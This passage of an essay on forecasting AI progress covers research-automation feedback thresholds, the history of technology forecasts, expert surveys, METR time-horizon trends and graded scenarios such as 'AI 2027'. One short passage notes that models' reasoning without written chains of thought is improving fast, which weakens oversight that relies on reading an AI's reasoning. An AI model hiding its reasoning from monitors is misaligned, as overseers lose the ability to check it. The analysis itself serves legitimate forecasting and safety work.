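They first assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, including compute for experiments, both triple every year. Each doubling of effort therefore doubles efficiency, so r is 1. They then use Epoch AI's data to estimate that doubling training compute raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

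The process sustains itself only if those 4.5 points in turn double research effort, which requires an increase of about 15% per point, or closer to 17% with compounding. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

They estimate the actual figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, productivity has risen by an average of about 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). To meet the threshold, it would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points.

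The 9% figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies to tasks that people do, which are only one part of research. If the true gain were twofold, the figure would be about 4%.

But the 15% is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and with their other inputs unchanged, these give quite different thresholds:

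| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Productivity gain needed per point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At tenfold growth, a 9% gain would be enough. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's surge in coding compute suggests it might be, the required gain would instead be higher than the table shows. The finding that AI is below the threshold is therefore a reasonable best guess, but it could be wrong.

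An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If AI made research only 1.3 times as productive over the first ten points and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last six, the recent gain would be about 21% a point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do not claim this has happened, but they think the effect of each extra point has been growing.

### More automation without more acceleration

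A sceptic can accept nearly all of these measurements and still expect no explosion. AI companies have had to increase their research effort greatly just to keep progress steady. Epoch AI estimates that total staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. That growth cannot last, since a company with 5,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would have 135,000 after three years. If AI only replaces this growth in human staff, the share of automated work could rise towards 100% while progress continues at its old pace.

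METR's finding counts against the simplest form of this view, because progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up and growth in training compute does not explain it. But the speed-up could be a one-time increase rather than an explosion. If AI doubled the speed of research and then stopped adding speed, ten years of progress would take five, which would still be a serious change.

Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. One doubling of the pace is too little to show whether the acceleration will compound, and it could have come from AI making the easiest improvements first. Cunningham and colleagues report that people have often seen AI's independent efforts to optimise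 algorithms run into diminishing returns quickly.

The sceptical case also has weaknesses. METR, which had better access than any other outsider has had, looked for bottlenecks and found none that would clearly stop further acceleration within a year. Each new model can also take on tasks that its predecessor could not, so diminishing returns for one model need not apply to the next. A lasting speed-up at Anthropic now seems more likely than not, but it is unclear whether it will keep growing.

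### Data that would help to settle it

Companies could answer much of this with records they already have or could easily collect. The lists that Cunningham and colleagues and Chan and colleagues have drawn up include:

- the training compute of models since 2024, which would show how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing and so improve estimates of r;
- spending on staff, on experiments and on running AI researchers, ideally over several years. There are almost no public data on the last of these;
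- the share of technical advances that AI produces, which would be a better measure of automation than its share of code;
- efficiency gains at several sizes of model, which would show whether better algorithms still help when compute stops growing;
- the time that training runs and experiments take, and how much they hold up other work.

A company could test whether extra staff or extra compute helps more by giving one or the other to randomly chosen teams. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They also propose a randomised trial in which some researchers get a more capable model than others, which would directly measure the gain they calculated to be 9%.

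Publishing all this could help competitors, and Anthropic gave the same reason for its redactions. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report such figures to governments and independent auditors, who could compare them across companies without making every detail public.

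## How well past technological breakthroughs were predicted

Nobody can yet tell from the data whether AI progress will keep accelerating by itself, so it matters how often people foresaw earlier technological thresholds. In nuclear energy, one of the worst predictions on record and one of the best were made only nine years apart.

### Two nuclear predictions

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards realized that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more.

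Rutherford's reasoning was sound for the experiments he knew. Physicists fired particles at atoms and hardly ever hit a nucleus, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. He had not considered a reaction that supplies its own particles. But Szilard could not have predicted when the breakthrough would come either. He did not know which element would sustain such a reaction and spent years testing the wrong ones. Chemists in Berlin did not find the first evidence that uranium nuclei can split until December 1938.

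As Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of graphite and uranium layer by layer in late 1942, they could predict when it would sustain a chain reaction. They relied on the multiplication factor, k, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous generation. If k is below 1, the chain reaction dies out. At 1 it sustains itself, and above 1 it grows. A bigger pile has a higher k because a smaller share of its neutrons escapes.

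The team could watch k approach 1. While k is below 1, each neutron from an outside source leads to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total. That is 10 neutrons at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. The team counted neutrons as the pile grew and plotted the inverse of the count, which falls to zero as k reaches 1. They extended the line and worked out that the 57th layer would be enough. The night crew finished that layer on 1 December and left the neutron-absorbing control rods in place. The next afternoon Fermi had the last rod pulled out, and the reaction sustained itself.

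The reaction also grew slowly enough to control. Most neutrons from fission appear at once, but about 0.65% emerge later, after some 13 seconds on average. The pile ran at a k of about 1.0006. Without the delayed neutrons, k would have been about 0.994, so the reaction could not grow until they arrived. If all the neutrons had appeared at once, the reaction would have doubled roughly every second. With the delay, doubling took more than a minute, which left enough time to push a rod back in. But there was a second, much more dangerous threshold just beyond the first, because above a k of about 1.0065 the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons. Fermi could avoid it because physicists had discovered delayed neutrons in 1939.

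Early in 1939, Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. By 1942 he could make better predictions because he had a theory that located the threshold and an instrument that measured the distance to it. AI researchers have neither. Their closest equivalent to the neutron multiplication factor, k, is the returns to research effort, r, and estimates of r range from well below 1 to well above it.

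### Why famous misses are a biased sample

In 1901 Wilbur Wright, who knew as much about flight as almost anyone alive, told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. Their latest glider had produced much less lift than the published tables implied. The brothers then built a wind tunnel, made their own measurements and flew in December 1903. Wilbur later said he had distrusted himself ever since and avoided all predictions.

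Stories like this are weaker evidence than they seem, because people retell pessimistic forecasts when success soon follows. A physicist who said in 1960 that fusion power stations were more than fifty years away would have been right, but few people would quote her. Even a forecaster whose probabilities are correct will sometimes look wrong. If a breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening each year and she says so every January, then in the year it happens she will have said there was a 95% chance it wouldn't.

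People also select successful predictions. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914, which looks prophetic if one ignores his other predictions. Muehlhauser (2019) observes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that people list hits or misses depending on whether they believe in long-range forecasting. A better assessment requires choosing cases systematically and counting both.

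### How often progress jumps

The most extensive count of sudden jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last substantially updated in 2020. It measures a jump by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and then rises from 600 to 800 in five years. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 100 years, so it came 95 years early.

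AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to at least a century. In 12 trends, or 32%, a jump of at least a century was also a clear break from a well-established trend. Ten events caused all of these breaks.

The researchers picked trends they suspected of containing jumps, so 32% is a loose upper limit for similar trends, not an estimate for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* checked 50 other technologies and found "big" discontinuities in 12. It supposes that only a third of those would pass a stricter test, which would lower the share to 8%. Even AI Impacts' trends averaged only 0.001 large, clear jumps per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per decade.

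Some jumps depend on which curve one fits to the earlier data. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships shows 11 jumps against a linear or exponential trend, but none of more than ten years' progress against a hyperbolic one.

A jump in a trend does not always surprise the people who cause it. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the height of structures, but anyone who had seen the plans could have predicted it. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, and the physicists who built them expected something like it, while the public knew nothing. AI companies that keep their best models to themselves could likewise expect a jump well before outsiders do.

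An important change can also happen without a jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the current boom in AI, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in error rates. Someone watching only that trend would have had little reason to expect the boom.

### How far ahead cost trends can be extrapolated

If most trends rarely jump, extending them should give fairly good forecasts. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested this on the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened.

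Nagy and colleagues compared six proposed laws of progress. The most accurate was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, was nearly as accurate. Forecast errors grew steadily over time, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by about 0.025 a year. The researchers forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

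Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained why errors grow like this. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so that each year it changes by the long-run trend plus a random shock that never fades. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

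The error is measured in units of the technology's typical yearly fluctuation. The τ inside the brackets comes from new shocks piling up. The τ²/m comes from having misjudged the trend, and it dominates when the forecaster has few data or looks far ahead. Taking the square root gives the typical size of the error:

| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 16 yearly changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
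| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. A version of the formula that allows for these runs fitted well.

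Forecasts are much better for some technologies than for others. When the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, the formula gives a typical error for forecasts five years ahead of about 9% for the cost of American milk and a factor of about 40 for the cost of DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more, which suggests that AI progress is hard to extrapolate.

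The sample makes the method look a little better than it is, because it leaves out 13 of the original 66 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement, such as nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Physicists predicted the first nuclear chain reaction to within a layer of bricks, but for decades experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three.

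These tests also cannot show whether people control the pace of progress. Under Moore's law, costs fall with time whatever anyone does, while under Wright's law they fall because people produce more, so producing less would slow progress. But production of nearly every technology in the data grew roughly exponentially, and in that case the two laws make the same forecasts. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. So a trend that has held through thirty years of growing effort may not continue if people cut that effort.

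### The record of long-range forecasts

A cost trend can give a rough idea of when solar power will become cheaper than coal, but not of when somebody will invent something new. People have mostly relied on experts and futurists to predict the timing of inventions.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright asked eight experts to judge the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The experts rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication as correct, but no more than half in any other field. The list was right about the widespread use of computers in business and wrong about human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 45% of the forecasts came true overall, but Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95%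 of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2017) concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

Science-fiction writers' non-fiction forecasts were about as accurate. The consultancy Arb Research scored them for Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Among forecasts that looked at least 30 years ahead and had a clear outcome, Isaac Asimov got 44% right, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. Karnofsky considers this respectable for casual guesses about the distant future. The software engineer Dan Luu thinks the record of futurists is quite bad, in a reply summarised by *futurist prediction methods and accuracy*.

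It is hard to say who is right because a hit rate means little unless we know how difficult the forecasts were. Getting half of a list right is impressive if each item had seemed to have a one-in-ten chance, but poor if most were obvious. Muehlhauser looked for past forecasting exercises that would settle the question. He found that forecasters had rarely stated their confidence, many forecasts were too vague to check, and there was usually no simple forecasting method to compare them with.

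Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct forecast. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) reports an accuracy of 76% or better. An earlier study, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), covered 81 forecasts from the 1990s about 2020. It counted a technology as available if a tested prototype or a product existed anywhere in the developed world by then, and it gave credit for partial success. This method mostly tests predictions of whether a technology would be developed, rather than when.

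Success rates are much lower when forecasts are judged on their dates. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. An event forecast in 2000 for 2010, for example, had to happen between 2007 and 2013. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38–39% of the time, and longer ones only 14% of the time, even though their margins were wider. Events happened earlier than predicted as often as later. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods such as extrapolating trends were best at predicting when.

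The futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions were also less accurate over longer periods. His 1999 predictions about 2009 were true or weakly true about as often as they were false or weakly false. Among those about 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

Predicting which inventions will matter seems to be at least as hard. Between 2001 and 2005, the magazine *Technology Review* named 40 emerging technologies that it expected to soon have a profound impact on the economy and daily life. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, found that only four of them had annual sales above $10 billion, based mostly on 2015 figures. The magazine missed eight other technologies with sales above that level, including smartphones and cloud computing.

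Sales are a crude measure of impact, and 2015 was too early to judge some of the magazine's choices. In 2001 it picked natural language processing, whose sales Funk put at between $1 billion and $5 billion. That field now includes ChatGPT and its competitors. The editors chose one of the most important technologies of the century but expected its impact too early.

The evidence suggests that trends are easier to predict than the dates of particular inventions, though nobody has tested both kinds of forecast on the same technologies. The evidence on how well people predict the consequences of technology is weaker. *Futurism's Track Record* gives its author's impression, from reading many old predictions, that futurists judged feasibility fairly well, were often too optimistic about dates and showed little ability to foresee long-term social effects. A forecast of falling computing costs therefore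 deserves more trust than a forecast of the year when computing will be cheap enough for superintelligence, which also depends on knowing how much computing superintelligence needs.

### Early-warning signals

Fermi could predict his threshold because he had a theory of where it was. Ecologists and climate scientists often lack such a theory, so they look for general signs that a system is close to a tipping point. The main idea is that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it becomes less stable, like a ball that rolls back more slowly as its bowl gets shallower.

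In the simplest model, x is the system's distance from its normal state, and in each period x becomes a × x plus a random disturbance. The closer a is to 1, the longer disturbances last. At a = 0.5, only 3% of a disturbance remains after five periods, but at a = 0.9, 59% does. Longer-lasting disturbances also accumulate, which raises the variance of x. The variance of x equals the variance of a single disturbance divided by 1 − a², so it is 1.3 times the single-disturbance variance at a = 0.5, 5.3 times at 0.9 and 50 times at 0.99. The neutron count in Fermi's pile rose for much the same reason, with k in place of a.

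These signals sometimes work. The ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake to upset its food web, and compared the lake with an undisturbed one nearby. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete. But the researchers were causing the change themselves and knew what to look for.

False alarms are common because variance can rise for other reasons, such as more changeable weather or a new measuring instrument. Historical tests can also make the signals look more reliable than they are. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations that were not approaching a tipping point and picked out those that had collapsed by chance. Many of these showed apparent warning signs, because a run of bad luck that ends in collapse looks like a slow recovery. Studying only famous collapses therefore creates the same kind of selection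 bias as collecting only famous failed predictions.

A large enough shock can also push a system past a tipping point without warning. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen found no such signals in Greenland ice cores before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age, which suggests that random fluctuations triggered the warmings. Even when the signals are real, they are a poor guide to timing. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used them to estimate that a major system of Atlantic currents would collapse between 2025 and 2095. Other researchers then varied the data and assumptions and got dates spread over thousands of years.

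For such signals to work on AI progress, that progress would need a normal state, such as a steady growth rate, to which it returned after disturbances. It would also have to approach the threshold slowly compared with its recovery time, with no single invention able to carry it across. Researchers would need many measurements on a consistent scale, but companies release major models only a few times a year, and benchmarks go out of date quickly.

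The warning would not appear even in the standard growth model. If AI does all the research and compute grows at a constant rate n, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at λn/(β − λ), provided β > λ. A small disturbance to that growth rate fades at the rate λn. If ideas became easier to find, so that β fell towards λ, recovery would not slow down. The growth rate would rise, but it would also rise if companies bought chips faster.

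Measuring the feedback directly, as Fermi did with k, is more promising. For AI, that would mean estimating how much one more point on Epoch AI's index raises research productivity. The estimate would be repeated with each new model to see whether it is approaching the threshold, which is uncertain but roughly 15%.

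## How well AI progress has been predicted

No forecast based on direct measurements of the AI feedback loop has reached its target date yet. Other AI forecasting methods have a longer record, and AI has progressed fast enough to test some of them.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues have repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which they define as being reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also ask when every occupation will be fully automatable.

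| Year of survey | Respondents | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Every occupation automatable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI researchers' estimate of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 estimates, so the researchers were probably reacting to progress they had not anticipated.

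In 2023, the answers to the two questions were 69 years apart, although they should be similar, because machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that wording can shift the estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Researchers tend to give later dates when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year that matches a given probability.

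Only some of the nearer dates can be checked so far. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026 and to drive a truck by 2027. GPT-4 could write such an essay in 2023, and driverless trucks began carrying freight in Texas in 2025, though only on a few routes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey, from April and May 2026. Its milestone is a commercially available AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panel members estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming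 it did.

The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance and 2047. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them were in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

News reports often drop the condition, which makes the forecast seem more certain than it is. An expert who held the median views would give the milestone a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). The conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so this expert's overall probability would reach 50% in about 2057. But the panel answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic and before most of the year's mathematical breakthroughs, and might well give earlier dates now.

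### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments cover nearer events, so organisers can score the predictions. Early tournament forecasts of AI progress were poor. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best AI score was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%.

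In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The median superforecaster said 2035, and the median AI expert said 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by the end of 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, had put the chance at 16% or more, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had put it at 8%.

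A later group of forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's forecasts of results for the end of 2025. Most of these people were junior, and half expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
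| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The mathematics forecast looks better than it was. OpenAI's o3 had already raised the best score from 2% to 24% by the time many forecasters answered, so they needed to predict a further rise of only 16 percentage points. The forecasters did worse on AI's effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did.

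People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on one-year benchmark forecasts as people who expected it later, so a good record on those forecasts does not show whose long-range forecast to believe. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about how much those scores have to do with human-level AI.

### Scaling laws

The most accurate forecasts in AI are of language models' training loss, which few people outside the field care about. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its training loss measures how badly it does so. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, the loss for that token is −log(p), and researchers average this over many tokens.

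In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in the compute used for training, over many orders of magnitude. When developers use compute well, loss is roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of compute, so ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times as much cuts it by about 29%.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

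But the advice drawn from the first scaling laws lasted only two years. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra compute on bigger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase training text as fast as model size. Their 70-billion-parameter model outperformed an older model four times its size.

Scaling laws also don't predict dates. They relate loss to compute, and people decide how much compute to buy and when. This is useful to anyone interested in control, because the same laws can be used to estimate the effect of a cap on compute. They can't be used to predict when a model will gain a particular ability.

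### Why abilities can arrive suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of abilities they called emergent, because smaller models lacked them and larger ones had them. For example, small versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, but performance rose sharply at around 13 billion parameters. The smaller models' scores stayed close to zero, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending them.

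Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p. The chance of getting the whole answer right is p^10, which is about 0.1% at p = 0.5, 11% at 0.8 and 60% at 0.95. Steady improvement in p therefore looks like a sudden leap if only perfect answers get credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, much of the suddenness disappeared.

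I think they were right about the measurements, but this settles less than people sometimes suppose.

The work a company can hand over to AI can change abruptly even when the AI's reliability on each step improves smoothly, because users usually need the whole answer. If an automated research project needs 50 steps in a row to go right, and the AI cannot repair its mistakes, the project succeeds 8% of the time at 95% reliability per step and 61% of the time at 99%.

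Later work has given each side of the dispute some support. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stays at chance until training loss falls below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. Schaeffer and other colleagues found in the same year that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the specific wrong answers listed, which is hard to infer from training loss.

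### Time horizons

METR's time horizon comes closer to measuring useful work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They run each AI agent six times on every task and fit a curve relating its success rate to the estimated human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

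An AI is usually several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works alone for two hours. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon has grown exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Such differences have a large effect on forecasts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025. Over the next 21 months, doubling every seven months would have raised the best horizon to 8 hours, while doubling every four months would have raised it to 38 hours.

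Growth in time horizons has followed the faster trend. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly raise the share of compute they use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The reported doubling time means horizons still grow tenfold a year, the same rate as when the post appeared.

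Experts were also too cautious about time horizons at 80% reliability. In April 2026 the longest was 1.5 hours, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert expected eight hours by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the 80% horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it would take about five months to go from three hours to eight.

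Extrapolating from a trend can also underestimate progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that the model has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes on tasks it must answer without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted a horizon of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The faster progress is a concern for oversight because people monitor AI partly by reading its written reasoning.

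METR is also running out of suitable tasks. In January its set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five. It estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a range of 170 to 729. Until November it regarded any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update, added much longer tasks, but its full title includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

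Longer horizons are also harder to interpret. METR (2026) noted in January that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that take months require people to work together. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and AI did badly on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Choosing what to study is a large part of AI research, so a week-long horizon on checkable tasks may overstate how close AI is to automating that research.

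### "AI 2027" and other scenarios

Scenario writers try to describe the ways many trends will interact. The best-known scenario is "AI 2027", which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company automates its coding and then its research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. "AI 2027" includes enough dated numbers for people to compare it with actual events.

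Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measurable items was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Item | Prediction | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
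| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Both graders helped write the scenario, and the 65% depends on their choices, such as averaging over categories of prediction. Across individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The time-horizon result is also ambiguous, because the published graph contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as on that graph, but 1.04 times as fast as in the model the graph should have shown. By July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their overall estimate to about 75%.

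This is a good result for a scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction, but the items graded so far mostly cover the scenario's early stages. Nothing that happened in 2025 tested its central claim, that automated research will turn into superintelligence within about a year.

The authors moved their own dates later during 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Other forecasters made similar changes. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* found that almost everyone it tracked who changed their forecast in 2025 chose a later date, and that everyone who did so between January and April 2026 chose an earlier one.

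In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI is progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

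That is a big revision to base mainly on one report, especially since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. The miss is still informative, because these forecasters expected faster progress than nearly anyone and yet had no warning from their detailed model of research automation, which they updated every few months.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", which predicted human-level AI by 2027, has been graded similarly. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of its major predictions on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one clearly wrong, which was that open-source models would fade. This error matters for control because Aschenbrenner's strategy assumed that a few American companies could stay well ahead.

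### The mathematics results of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a good test because an AI can't have memorised the answers. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers estimated that around 2050 AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. This was later than their estimate for almost any other task in the survey.

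Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992 and 2025.

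Some people came much closer. In 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that he expected the AI of 2026, properly used, to be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research". His date was very accurate, though AI went on to play a larger role than co-author. But one good forecast doesn't establish a reliable method for predicting AI progress.

The previous record was four of those 100 problems in a year, so extrapolating from past counts would have predicted only a handful in 2026. Benchmark scores were more informative, but there was no rule for converting a score of 40% on FrontierMath into a date for solving the Riemann hypothesis. A proof is also an extreme case of all-or-nothing marking, because one wrong step invalidates it.

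The results do not show that AI research will go the same way, because much of that research is hard for a computer to check, unlike a proof.

### What AI researchers expect of an intelligence explosion

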